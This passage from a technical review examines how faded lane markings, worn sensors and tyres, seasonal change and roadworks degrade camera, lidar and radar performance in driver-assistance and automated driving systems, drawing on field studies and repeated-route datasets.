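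Simulation is also limited by what someone has put into it. The benchmark's partly covered stop signs come from a few designs chosen by researchers, and the Apollo tests supplied perfect positions and contained no worn paint. To put a faded line into a paired test, a tester needs measurements from real roads and sensors of how much light such a line reflects, how this changes when the road is wet, and how the camera responds.

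## Measurements of worn road markings and worn vehicle parts

Road authorities usually describe the condition of a marking with two figures, the luminance coefficient under diffuse light (*Qd*) for daylight and retroreflectivity (*RL*) for headlamps at night. Each gives the marking's brightness from a driver's position about 30 metres away, per unit of light falling on it. The unit is mcd/m²/lx, which engineers often shorten to mcd. Both figures are based on what a human driver needs, so they may be poor predictors of what a camera or lidar will detect.

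### How a camera finds a line

A painted line appears in an image as two sharp changes in brightness, from dark road to light paint and back. The classical method converts the image to greyscale, smooths out speckle and searches for these changes. It keeps pairs that are about one line's width apart and fits a curve through them. Many newer systems use a neural network trained on labelled images, but they also need a visible difference between the paint and the road.

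One measure of that difference is Weber contrast:

*C = (Lm − Lp) / Lp*

The contrast *C* between a marking and the road is (*Lm* − *Lp*) / *Lp*, where *Lm* is the brightness of the marking and *Lp* that of the pavement. If the paint is 2.5 times as bright as dark asphalt, *C* is 1.5. On concrete twice as bright as that asphalt, the same paint is only 1.25 times as bright as the road, and *C* falls to 0.25. New paint on concrete can therefore be harder to detect than worn paint on asphalt. In trials described in *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles*, Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, found that this contrast was critical for lane detection.

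The width of a line matters mostly at a distance. With a 12 mm lens and pixels 5.86 micrometres across, a line 10 cm wide covers about seven pixels at 30 metres and three or four at 60 metres. A 15 cm line covers about ten pixels at 30 metres and five at 60 metres. When a line is a few pixels wide, many of those pixels mix paint and road, which reduces the contrast, and ragged edges reduce it further.

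At night, road markings depend on small glass beads in the paint's surface to reflect headlamp light back towards the vehicle. Traffic knocks the beads out, which lowers the markings' retroreflectivity. Rain also lowers it while it lasts, because a film of water covers the beads and reflects much of the light forwards, away from the vehicle. Some markings have a raised texture that helps the water drain.

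### Tests on motorways and test tracks

In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) compared the authorities' two figures with sensor data. They drove a camera and a lidar along nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway, once in each of four conditions: dry and moist by day, dry and wet by night. They labelled the markings in the images by hand and calculated how strongly each stood out. One author works for a company in the road-marking materials business, though the results do not all favour existing products.

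At night, retroreflectivity predicted the camera's contrast for white lines well, accounting for 76% to 91% of the variation, even in the wet. By day, *Qd* did not predict camera contrast. The authors think the paint was so bright in daylight that it had already reached the camera's maximum pixel value, so extra brightness made no difference. The lowest *Qd* in their sample was 124 mcd, while German guidelines recommend renewal at 104. The lines were therefore all in fairly good condition, and the daytime result may not hold for badly worn ones.

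Unlike a camera, lidar supplies its own light. Its contrast was about three times the camera's by day, and retroreflectivity predicted lidar contrast well on dry or moist roads. On the wet road at night, however, the camera's contrast was three to five times the lidar's. *Visibility of various road markings for machine vision* found that moisture reduced camera contrast by 80% on average and the strength of the lidar return by 84%. If a dry line is ten times as bright as the road, an 80% loss leaves it twice as bright. Greyish paint that imitated severe wear gave the poorest results of all the materials.

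The Texas A&M Transportation Institute tested complete camera systems for *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a closed course in Texas, a stretch of Minnesota road with special test markings, and 37 sites near Minneapolis. They recorded how far ahead a camera from the supplier Mobileye tracked each line, and with what confidence. They also drove four 2022 cars with driver assistance (a Ford, a Tesla and two Toyotas) through the Minneapolis sites.

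Brighter markings gave longer detection distances, and repainting an old 10 cm line at the same width improved detection substantially. Where markings were of lower quality, some of the cars lost track of them by day and by night. Extra width made less difference than the team had expected. On the closed course, 15 cm lines performed about as well as 10 cm lines at night and worse by day. The team still recommended 15 cm lines, partly because it expected them to remain detectable for longer as they wore, but it had no badly worn 15 cm lines to test this on.

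Researchers have proposed various minimum values. Pike and colleagues review a study for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP) in which a contrast level of 2.5 gave reliable detection in most conditions. Swedish tests of lane-departure warnings led to a minimum retroreflectivity of 70 mcd on dry roads and 20 on wet ones. EuroRAP, a European road assessment programme, recommended 150 for dry roads and 35 for wet ones. In another test, detection kept improving up to about 400 mcd. These figures come from different cameras and criteria for success, so an authority whose lines meet one of the minimums can't assume every vehicle will detect them.

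Low sun affected detection more than wear did in several of these tests. The NCHRP study found that glare reduced detection confidence more than any other factor. In Sweden, the warning systems worked 99% of the time on main roads in good conditions and 92% at night in rain, but only 50% when driving into an extremely low sun. A line that is bright enough for most of the day may therefore be too dim for half an hour in the evening, when the sun is low.

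### Production cars on faded lines

Lane keeping assist steers a car towards the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) studied it using more than 280 hours of recordings, mostly from Florida. In good conditions the cars stayed within 20 cm of the lane centre. Faded lines, low contrast and sharp curves were the most common conditions in cases where a car strayed more than 25 cm from the centre or the system switched off.

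In one recording, a car on a pale road with white lines drifted 40 cm to the right and then 80 cm to the left while a large truck was passing on the left. The driver took over. The case shows that a loss of contrast can make a car drift, but the overall counts alone don't show how much fading raises the risk, since a condition can be common among failures simply because it is common on the road.

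A later study with data from the same collection has more mixed results. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 production car models. The data included, for each second, whether the car's display reported the lane as detected and the confidence of openpilot, a separate camera system recording the same road.

| Make | "Not detected", clear lines | "Not detected", faded lines |
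|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | 14% | 23% |
| Honda | 5% | 9% |
| Toyota and Lexus | 31% | 21% |

For all makes together, fading had no measurable effect on the display. The separate camera had low confidence in 8% of seconds on clear lines and 13% on faded ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for speed, lighting and other conditions. The vehicle model alone predicted the display fairly well compared with chance, and adding all the road conditions improved the prediction only a little. Paint measurements are therefore of limited use to an operator that has not tested its own vehicle on worn lines.

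### Leftover lines, sealant and worn signs

An old line can also remain visible after it has been removed. Grinding off the paint leaves a strip with a different texture, which may catch low sun or hold water. Bitumen strips used to seal cracks can resemble painted lines too. They are usually darker than the road, but they have two parallel edges and can shine in the wet or against the sun.

When Biermeier and colleagues set an edge detector's threshold low enough to find 80% of the edges of real markings, it also risked accepting the edges of asphalt patches by day and the reflections of traffic signs on the wet road at night. The patches were invisible to the camera after dark, so a daytime test of that segment would give little information about the night. Lowering a detection threshold to find worn paint also admits more patches, scars and sealant, so wear can increase false detections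 as well as misses.

Pike and colleagues cite earlier work that lists removal scars and crack sealant among the possible causes of detection failure, but without error rates. In 2018 the carmakers' US trade association asked for fewer tar lines parallel to the lane and for protection of new markings from "ghost markings". In the Minneapolis tests, some cars tried to follow dotted guide lines for turning traffic where these crossed the lanes going straight on at large intersections, and the driver had to take over. These lines were valid markings, but a leftover line at the same angle could have a similar effect.

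iMOVE Australia (2020) summarises a trial of seven cars over 5,500 km of Queensland motorway, in which temporary roadworks markings and other irregularities in the road surface made lane keeping disengage. The cars also misread or failed to read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels. Those signs were not worn, so the figures say nothing about fading, but they do show that a sign which drivers can read may still defeat a camera.

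There is less evidence on worn signs than on worn lines. Pike and colleagues say research into how automated vehicles use signs is only just beginning. In principle, a faded sign fails in the same way as a faded line, because its symbols have low contrast with their background. With the camera described above, a speed sign 60 cm across is about 20 pixels wide at 60 metres and its digits are only a few pixels wide, so partial fading could make the vehicle read an 80 as a 30. A prior map can supply the content of a permanent sign, which reduces the risk until the speed limit changes.

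### What lidar and a prior map change

All the road tests of steering above used driver assistance, which generally follows the lines it can detect and leaves the rest to the driver. An ADS with lidar and a prior map can instead locate itself by kerbs, poles and walls, so a faded line may not change its path.

Lidar can also compensate for poor light. *Cyclops* (2026) compares lane detectors trained on camera images with detectors trained on images made from lidar reflections. The camera detector's accuracy was 96.5% in bright conditions and 71.2% in near darkness, while the lidar detector's accuracy was between 93.3% and 96.1% in all lighting conditions. This seems to conflict with the Minnesota tests, where the camera tracked lines farther at night than by day. Differences in headlamps or training images may explain the discrepancy. Neither result shows how a vehicle would drive, because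 a detector with 71% accuracy might be dangerous unless the vehicle also has a good map.

The protection is weakest when the sensors fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that camera and lidar each miss a line in 1% of frames on dry roads and 30% on wet ones, and that the road is wet 10% of the time. Each sensor then misses the line in 3.9% of frames overall. If the misses were unrelated, both sensors would miss it in 0.15% of frames (0.039 × 0.039). But because most misses happen on wet roads, both miss it in about 0.9% of frames, six times as many, even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather. The measured losses of 80% and 84% make a shared weakness in the wet plausible.

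A map also helps less on a rural road with few fixed landmarks, where painted lines may be among the few features the vehicle can match to the map. How much the map protects the vehicle depends on how the software weighs it against the live image. The shuttle described earlier had a prior map and still went wrong because its developers had given live detection priority.

### Misaligned sensors and dirty glass

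The same fading can affect one vehicle more than another because sensors and glass also wear. A sensor turned by half a degree misplaces an object 50 metres away by 44 cm sideways, and this error grows in proportion to distance. If the fusion software pairs a camera detection with a lidar return only when they lie within 50 cm of each other, a half-degree disagreement between the sensors prevents matches beyond about 57 metres. At larger angles, matching fails at shorter distances.

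A camera that tilts up or down can cause larger errors. A system that relies on a single camera can estimate an object's distance from the angle between the horizon and the point where the object meets the road. With the camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a point 50 metres away is 1.72 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate becomes 39 or 71 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so they avoid this error. Software can also correct a slow drift in the camera's angle by checking where straight lane lines meet in the image, but the lines must be visible.

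Dirt and fine scratches scatter light across the image. Bright sun on a dirty windscreen adds roughly the same extra brightness *V* to the paint and to the road, so the contrast becomes:

*C = (Lm − Lp) / (Lp + V)*

If paint has a brightness of 250 and the asphalt has a brightness of 100, the paint is 2.5 times as bright as the road through clean glass. If dirt on the glass adds 100 to both, the ratio falls to 350/200, or 1.75. If the paint has worn to a brightness of 200, the ratio is 2.0 through clean glass and 1.5 through dirty glass. A detector that needs a ratio of 1.6 would miss the line only when the paint is worn and the glass is dirty, so a road inspection and a workshop check could each find nothing seriously wrong.

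Chips and larger patches of dirt hide or blur part of a camera's view. They stay in the same place in the image, so an object may disappear each time it passes behind them. Dirt on a lidar's cover weakens the light twice, on the way out and on the way back. If the cover lets through 70% of the light each way, 49% of the usual signal returns. The return from a surface that fills the beam weakens with the square of distance, so a dark object that the lidar could just detect at 100 metres is now detectable only up to about 70 metres.

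These are calculations from geometry and optics, and they assume the vehicle makes no correction. Actual losses depend on how quickly mounts shift and glass gets dirty in a given fleet, and on how often the operator cleans and recalibrates the sensors.

### Tyres, brakes and a planner that assumes too much

Wear in tyres and brakes can lengthen the stopping distance. For a vehicle braking at the limit of its grip on a level road, this distance is:

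*d = v² / (2μg)*

Here *v* is the speed, *μ* the friction between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². As an example, a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its available friction falls from 0.7 to 0.5, both assumed values. A polished road surface, or worn tread on a damp road, could cause such a fall.

| Friction | Calculation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
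| 0.7 | 225 / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) | 16.4 m |
| 0.5 | 225 / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) | 22.9 m |

The extra 6.5 metres do not include the distance travelled during the delay before the brakes act. Worn brakes may lengthen that delay, and at this speed each extra 0.2 seconds adds another 3 metres. Worn pads have less effect on the braking distance the formula gives, as long as the brakes can still reach the limit of the tyres' grip.

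Suppose the vehicle is approaching a parked van. It can stop behind the van, with 40 metres to spare, or move into the next lane, where it would have 20 metres clear before a stationary queue. The planner accepts the lane change if the clear distance is at least the stopping distance. Using a stored friction of 0.7, it calculates a stopping distance of 16.4 metres and changes lane. That choice is safe with good tyres, but with worn tyres the vehicle needs 22.9 metres and reaches the queue at 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h) even if it brakes as hard as it can. Stopping behind the van would have been safe with either set of tyres.

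The planner's choice is wrong for any clear distance between 16.4 and 22.9 metres. Below that range it would stay in lane anyway, and above it there is enough room even with worn tyres. Unlike the faded line, the worn tyres change which choice is safe without changing what the planner does. The vehicle would follow the same path as it did before the wear until it had to brake hard.

A developer can protect against this by adding a margin to the calculated stopping distance. A margin of 40% would exactly cover the fall in friction from 0.7 to 0.5, but the vehicle would then reject many gaps that are safe with good tyres. The vehicle could also estimate friction while driving and update the stored value. But gentle driving reveals little about the limit of grip, so the estimate may be poor when the planner needs it.

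### Gradual wear and sudden loss

The physical measurements mostly change gradually. A dimmer line has less contrast at night, and a camera detects it from a shorter distance. The output of a lane detector can still switch between two states, and then the effect of steady wear is uneven. Suppose a detector's score varies from frame to frame around an average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the software needs 0.5 to accept a line:

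| Average score | Frames in which the line is lost |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

Each row adds the same amount of wear. The first step adds about 2 percentage points of lost frames, and the last adds 34. The decline accelerates over months, but each loss happens suddenly during a drive.

Yang and colleagues measured how often each display switched to "not detected" and how long it stayed there, because systems that lose the line for the same share of time can behave quite differently. A system that loses the line for 2 seconds in every 10 and one that loses it for 20 seconds in every 100 both lose it 20% of the time. A vehicle can often bridge a 2-second loss by continuing along its last estimate of the lane, but not a 20-second loss.

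For Hyundai, the median loss lasted 5 seconds on clear lines and 14 on faded ones. A car at 90 km/h travels 350 metres in 14 seconds. Honda's losses stayed short, at 3 to 4 seconds, but seemed to start more often on faded lines. On faded lines, Toyota's display switched to "not detected" about as often as on clear ones and recovered somewhat faster. Few of these differences were statistically significant, and the recordings lasted a minute, which cut off some of the longer losses. The results suggest that wear can make sudden losses longer or more frequent, depending on the system.

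The displays also gave poor warning. Yang and colleagues used the pattern of agreement between the display, the second camera and the driver's steering to estimate when the lines were hard to see. The display showed "not detected" in only 47% of those seconds. In half of the periods when the second camera's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never changed, and when it did change, it usually did so immediately.

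When the display gave no warning of degraded lane detection and the driver was not steering, the car's sideways movement over the next three seconds varied about 60% more than when both systems detected the lane. Part of this difference may be measurement noise, because the position data came from the second camera, whose confidence was low. Honda's display flagged 79% of the degraded seconds, so the low figures for the other makes are not an unavoidable limit of the technology. Complete warnings matter more in an ADS, because there is no driver to notice a failure that the system does not flag.

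These studies compared different lines in different states, and the worst states were rare. None followed one line from new paint to bare road with the same vehicle. The data support a gradual decline in the signal and sudden losses in the output, but do not show how much wear a particular system can tolerate before the losses become frequent.

### Who should adapt

Road authorities could maintain markings to a standard that cameras can use, or developers could build systems that cope with the markings as they are. The dispute over which should happen is partly about money, because public bodies own most roads and would be paying for markings that mostly benefit vehicles they don't own.

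Better upkeep of road markings would help vehicles already in use. In the US, 86.3% of model year 2023 cars have lane keeping assist, according to a figure cited by Yang and colleagues. Few of those cars will ever get a better camera, but repainting a line helps all of them. It also helps human drivers, so the money is not wasted if automated driving develops more slowly than expected. Wang and colleagues add that rural roads often lack consistent markings, and that without investment the people who use them would gain least from the technology.

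Some authorities have accepted this argument. According to Austroads' *Pavement marking performance specification considers automated vehicles*, most road agencies in its region have agreed that all markings should be machine-readable. Australian standards already call for action at 150 mcd, and some agencies are painting 150 mm edge lines. Pike and colleagues recommend that Minnesota maintain markings on all its roads to a higher level than the national manual requires. Their strongest specific proposal is a dotted line across the mouth of each exit ramp, which is also fairly cheap. Without one, several of the test cars drifted towards the ramp or entered it.

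The argument against relying on road authorities is that they cannot guarantee good markings on every road every day. Snow and leaves hide even new markings, and lines begin to wear as soon as traffic drives over them. Cost is also a constraint. The US Federal Highway Administration proposed in 2020 to require 15 cm wide lines on all freeways and most faster roads, but dropped the requirement in 2023 after agencies objected that the cost would recur with every repainting. Some agencies said they might stop marking minor roads where the law did not require lines, which could cause more crashes. Pike and colleagues consider the decision reasonable given how broad the proposal was, though they think a narrower version would have met fewer objections.

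Authorities also lack a reliable target for road markings. The proposed minimums differ by more than a factor of two, and the usual daytime measurement did not predict camera contrast on the German motorway. Developers know what their own sensors need and can change the software. ASCE's *Engineers algorithm helps automated vehicles overcome poor road lane markings* (2024) describes how researchers drove an instrumented car on a highway and a closed site and developed an algorithm to compensate for poor lines. Lidar and maps can also reduce the dependence on paint.

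The argument for better road upkeep seems stronger for driver assistance than for an ADS, because cars with driver assistance are numerous and hard to change. Most of the responsibility for an ADS should lie with its developer and operator, because they choose where the vehicle runs and can restrict it to roads or weather in which they have tested it. An ADS that needs perfect paint to stay in its lane is not ready for public roads. Even an ADS that can handle worn paint benefits from maintenance, particularly the removal of old lines, because software that tolerates a faint line may be more likely to follow a wrong one.

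The operator and the road authority could at least work from a shared measurement. An operator with a fixed route could report how strongly the markings contrast with the road in its camera images. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) proposes simple scores for contrast and continuity that ordinary dashcams could supply. A low score can also come from shadow, poor light or a dirty lens, so the operator would have to rule these out before asking the authority to repaint.

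## Recordings of the same roads across seasons and through roadworks

The shuttle's operator could also record every trip around the loop for a year. The walls and kerbs stay the same while the light, leaves, snow and sometimes the lane layout change. If the software can locate the shuttle at a bend in March but not in July, the shape of the bend can't be the reason. Researchers have recorded several routes this way, and their recordings are the closest real-road equivalent to paired tests in a simulator.

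Most driving datasets cover many roads once each. If a detector does worse on a snowy street in one city than on a dry street in another, the cause could be the snow or the street. Repeated recordings of a single route have a drawback too. Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boreas Road Trip* that developers may tune their software to that one road.

Recording the same road repeatedly does not separate every cause. Leaves, high sun and summer traffic arrive together, so one July drive can't show which of them mattered. The recording vehicle's sensors also age. Between two sets of recordings in Toronto, one of the lidar's 128 beams began to measure distances as too short, probably because of wear, and Lisus and colleagues had to remove its points. As in simulation, an effect also has to be larger than the ordinary variation between repeated drives to count.

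### The main datasets

Oxford RobotCar, published in 2017, is the largest of these datasets, with 100 drives of one route. Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Ithaca365*, count only one drive with snow. They add that Oxford RobotCar has no object labels because it was made for localisation (working out the vehicle's position and heading).

Their own dataset contains 40 drives around a loop in Ithaca, New York, some before snowploughs had cleared the road and some after. They say they recorded it over a year and a half, but *Memorize What Matters* (2024), which reuses the recordings, dates them from August 2021 to March 2022. If the shorter period is right, the dataset has no drives from late spring or early summer.

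*Boreas* (2022) describes a year of drives on a route near the University of Toronto. The 44 drives include sunshine, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, according to the summary in *PhyMo* (2026). Its successor, Boreas-RT, by Lisus and colleagues, has 60 drives over nine routes, from suburbs to farmland and tunnels. For *4Seasons* (2020), Wenzel, Wang and colleagues recorded nine environments in Germany by day and night. A later benchmark, *4Seasons* (2023), uses those recordings to test how well camera-based systems can recognise a place after its appearance has changed.

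| Dataset | Size | Roads | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford RobotCar | 1,000 km, 100 drives | One route | Camera, lidar |
| Boreas | Over 350 km, 44 drives | Mainly one 8 km suburban route | Camera, lidar, radar |
| Boreas-RT | 643 km, 60 drives | Nine routes | Camera, lidar, radar |
| 4Seasons | Over 350 km | Nine environments | Stereo camera |
| Ithaca365 | 40 drives | One 15 km loop | Camera, lidar |

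### Lidar and radar through a Toronto year

Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, built a map of the Boreas route from one drive on 26 November 2020. They localised the vehicle against that map on ten later drives, the last a year afterwards.

The map is a chain of small local maps, each made from three sensor scans and placed about every 10 metres. When the vehicle returns, the software pairs each point in the live scan with the nearest point in the closest local map. It calculates the shift and rotation that bring the pairs together, applies them, and repeats the process until the result stops changing. This gives the vehicle's position relative to the mapped road.

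These are the sideways errors on some of the drives:

| Drive | Conditions | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2020 | Eight days after the mapping drive | 6.0 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 26 January 2021 | Snowstorm | 2.3 cm | 4.8 cm |
| 29 June 2021 | Rain, trees in full leaf | 2.5 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 8 September 2021 | Night, trees in full leaf | 3.0 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 28 November 2021 | A year after the mapping drive | 2.5 cm | 5.8 cm |

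Over all ten drives, the mean localisation error was 3.1 cm for lidar and 6.1 cm for radar. The reference positions have an error of 2 to 4 cm, so the small differences between lidar drives mean little. The largest lidar error came on the drive closest in time to the mapping drive. These results show no sign of a seasonal effect on lidar localisation.

This is surprising, because leaves change much of what a lidar measures. A bare tree returns a trunk and some branches, and the same tree in June returns a broad, irregular surface that may also hide the wall behind it. The explanation is probably in how Burnett and colleagues select points. For each point they look at how its neighbours spread out, and calculate a score:

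*s = 1 − λ_min / λ_max*

Here *λ_max* is the spread in the widest direction and *λ_min* the spread in the narrowest. Points on a wall spread far along it and very little through it, so *s* is close to 1. In a bush, the narrowest spread might be a third of the widest, which gives an *s* of 0.67. The software keeps only points with *s* above 0.95, up to 20,000 per scan. In the snowstorm this removed most of the snowflakes, and the position stayed accurate although ice blocked a quarter of the lidar's view. It would presumably remove most leaves too, but on a street of houses enough points on walls and the ground remain to locate the vehicle.

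Radar showed a different trend, with its error along the road rising from 8.2 cm on the December drive to 19.0 cm a year later. The trees were bare on both drives, so leaves can't explain the rise. When the researchers matched the same live radar scans to the lidar map instead, the error along the road fell over the year, from 13.5 to 6.8 cm. A changed roadside should have made both errors worse. A drift in the radar's measurements or timing would fit better, which would mean that the vehicle had changed rather than the road.

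These results conflict with some common advice. In *Handling change during operation*, Matthew Gadd of the University of Oxford describes lidar as sensitive to weather and recommends radar because darkness does not affect it and rain and fog affect it little. His example shows lidar range shrinking as rain increases to 17 mm per hour. The University of York publishes this guidance, which is based on the Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) project. Burnett and colleagues found lidar more accurate than radar for localisation even in a snowstorm, and suggest that radar may have the advantage only in rain above 25 mm per hour, dense fog or dust. Both can be right, because a vehicle can localise itself by walls 20 metres away after its lidar has lost the ability to detect a pedestrian at 100 metres. Good localisation in bad weather is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle can detect other road users.

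### Snowbanks and open country

Snow on the ground had a clearer effect than snow in the air. After a heavy storm, Lisus and colleagues drove their suburban route between banks of ploughed snow. They made one map from a clear day and another from a day with snowbanks, and tested each map in both conditions:

| Map made on | Driven on | Sideways error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Clear days | 1.4 cm | 3.0 cm |
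| Clear day | Days with snowbanks | 2.5 cm | 18.9 cm |
| Day with snowbanks | Clear days | 2.2 cm | 17.1 cm |
| Day with snowbanks | Days with snowbanks | 2.1 cm | 5.6 cm |

The snow raised the ground beside the road, and the matching process fitted this higher surface to the lower one. This barely affected the sideways position, but the 19 cm error in height is more than the height of many kerbs. If the software used the mapped ground height to separate the road surface from objects, it could miss a low object or treat the road as an obstacle.

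That accuracy may even be misleading, because a snowbank also narrows the lane. Suppose one covers the right-hand 60 cm of the shuttle's 3.2-metre lane. The shuttle is 2.1 metres wide, so if it keeps to the centre of the mapped lane, its right side runs 5 cm into the snow. If it centred itself in the remaining space, it would have 25 cm on each side. The localisation is correct in this case, and the error is to assume that the whole mapped lane is still clear.

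Results differed much more between routes than between seasons. Lisus and colleagues counted a drive as a success if the error stayed below 3 metres both along and across the road, a generous limit. Lidar succeeded on all 13 suburban and industrial drives, but failed on all 12 drives through a tunnel and on an elevated motorway, where long plain walls look the same every few metres. Software that matches shapes can measure the vehicle's distance from such a wall but not its position along the wall. Radar also failed on the elevated motorway.

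Vegetation probably matters more where there is little else to match. The team recorded a farm route on two days a month apart, and the plants and parked farm machinery changed a lot in between. Radar failed on four of nine drives, while lidar succeeded on all nine, with an error of 4 cm sideways and 41 cm along the road. The failures can't be attributed to plant growth alone, because the team also followed another car to raise dust in half of the recordings, and parts of the route have no landmarks at all. Still, the results from the Toronto suburb are not a reliable guide to performance on country roads.

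### What leaves, sun and snow do to a camera

A camera depends on appearance, which changes more than shape does. *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* (Gadd) lists lens flare, dirt on the lens, and vegetation that fills most of the view among the causes of error, but gives no measurements of how much each contributes.

Leaves can hide a sign completely or shorten the distance at which it becomes visible. Suppose a sign stands 4 metres to the right of the camera's path, and a hedge 10 metres in front of the sign comes within 3.5 metres of that path. The camera can first see the sign from 80 metres away. If the hedge has grown another half-metre towards the road by the next season, that distance falls to 40 metres. At 50 km/h, the time to read the sign and respond falls from 5.8 seconds to 2.9. A vehicle that reads the sign in under a second would drive the same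 in both seasons, but one that needs several clear frames at long range might brake late.

Low sun can make both the paint and the road brighter than the camera can record. Both then reach the maximum pixel value, and later processing can't recover the lost contrast between them. The camera can shorten its exposure, but then a pedestrian in the shade may become too dark to detect.

Repeated recordings can easily miss this. Around the equinoxes the sun rises almost due east and sets almost due west, so a driver on an east–west street may face it at the same time of day for a few weeks and then not for months. Monthly drives could miss the worst days. Ithaca365 sorts its drives into sunny, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night, so drives under a high midday sun and drives into a blinding evening sun get the same label. The Swedish tests of lane-departure warnings described earlier remain better evidence.

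The Ithaca recordings do give figures for other conditions. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues trained a network to mark the road surface in camera images, including parts under snow or behind cars. They labelled snow-covered roads by projecting the road's outline from a clear day into the snowy image. The network's score is the area where the marked and true road overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect score is 100%.

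| Tested in | Beyond 30 m, trained in sun | Beyond 30 m, trained in the same condition | Within 30 m, trained in sun | Within 30 m, trained in the same condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 57.3 | 57.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Cloud | 51.7 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| Rain | 49.8 | 55.5 | 88.4 | 94.9 |
| Snow | 47.0 | 54.6 | 88.7 | 92.9 |
| Night | 46.7 | 55.1 | 90.0 | 93.6 |

Training only in sunshine lowered scores by about 7 points on the distant road and by 4 to 7 on the nearby road. With suitable training data, snow and night were only slightly harder than sun. Much of the weather effect therefore came from the network's training rather than the camera's limits. Distance had a far larger effect than weather.

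The design of the network also mattered. An older one, trained in the same sunny conditions, fell from 49.0% in sun to 22.0% at night on the distant road. A mismatch between training and test conditions could also hurt the newer network, which scored 31.2% at night after training only on cloudy days. These scores are averages over many places, so to find brittleness, a researcher would compare the same place on different days and look for spots where the marked road suddenly changes shape.

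*Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses Ithaca365 to study how uncertain a camera's position estimate is. It uses one sunny, one snowy and one night drive as references and tests on another drive from each condition, with about 10,000 images per drive. The test covers many places but only one drive in each condition, so it can't distinguish the effects of snow in general from those of that particular snowy day.

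### One shared appearance, or several maps

Engineers can try to remove seasonal differences from an image before the rest of the software uses it. A simple version translates a night image into a sunny one. In his guidance on handling change, Gadd describes a network that instead translates images from every difficult condition into one shared appearance. The network itself learns whichever appearance makes the next task easiest, and the result does not look natural to a person.

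Using a shared appearance also reduces the number of mappings needed. With five conditions, translating each into every other takes 20 mappings, while translating all of them into a shared appearance takes five. Gadd says the shared appearance works better for dividing an image into road, vehicles and so on, but gives no figures. The danger is that a translated image may contain details the camera never recorded, and Gadd uses the word "hallucinate" for this kind of translation. If snow covers a lane line, the network can draw a plausible one, but the drawn line provides no new evidence of where the real one is.

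Another approach stores several maps of the same place and adds one only when the existing maps no longer match what the sensors record. The snowbank results support this, since a map from a snowy day cut the vertical error from 18.9 to 5.6 cm. At the 86.4 MB per kilometre of Burnett and colleagues' lidar maps, four versions of a 100 km network take about 35 GB, so storage is not a serious obstacle. However, the operator has to record the snowy version first, so it isn't available on the first morning after a storm.

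### What general-purpose models miss in roadworks

Unlike seasons, which mostly change only how a road looks, roadworks change its lanes, using objects that are rare in ordinary driving data. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) presents 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. The team at Carnegie Mellon University photographed about a third of the images in Pittsburgh and took the rest from road-inspection videos. They labelled 15 kinds of object, such as cones, drums, barriers, arrow boards and workers, and found 360 different texts on temporary signs.

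They first tried two general-purpose detectors that can look for any object a user names. These scored 2.9 and 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding, placing and naming objects correctly with few false alarms. A standard detector that they trained on their own images scored about 30. The difference overstates what fine-tuning alone would add to a general-purpose model, because the standard detector is a different kind of detector and the test images came from the same collection as its training images.

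Ghosh and colleagues also used the trained detector to search two large driving datasets from other groups for images with at least three work-zone objects of two kinds, filling a tenth of the picture. In one dataset, it found 411 images, of which 85% were correct, compared with 32 images and 52% for a general-purpose detector.

The written descriptions allow a more direct comparison before and after fine-tuning. The team asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe each work zone for a vehicle's planner. It scored 9.9 out of 100 for agreement with a human description before fine-tuning and 42.7 after. The fine-tuned model still mentioned objects that were not there. Giving it the detector's output as well raised the score to 46.6 and reduced these errors.

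Distant signs were hard to read. On signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, a text-reading model got 13% of words right. Cropping each sign and doubling its size before reading it raised this to 35%, without further training. That is still poor for a sign such as "lane closed ahead", which is most useful from far away.

The models that did badly date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise far more. Differences between cities are likely to remain a problem for longer. Barricades and vertical panels vary in appearance from city to city, and a detector trained in one city scored 14 points lower on barricades and 21 points lower on panels in other cities than one trained on all the cities. Methods for adapting it without new labels helped little. A contractor who switches suppliers could create a similar difference on a route the vehicle has already driven.

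Some small changes should alter what the vehicle does, as with the amber light. In one of the team's videos, a worker holds a sign that reads "STOP" and turns it to "SLOW" once a truck has passed. The vehicle may then go, although every object in the scene is the same.

Nearly all the images in ROADWork show daylight and good weather, and they come from single visits. The dataset therefore shows what models miss in work zones, but not how a given street changes for the vehicle when roadworks begin.

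### Finding where the map is out of date

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) covers the reverse case, in which the road has changed but the vehicle's map has not. Its dataset, part of the Argoverse 2 collection, contains 1,043 recordings of about 54 seconds each from six North American cities. More than 200 include a real change to lane lines or a pedestrian crossing.

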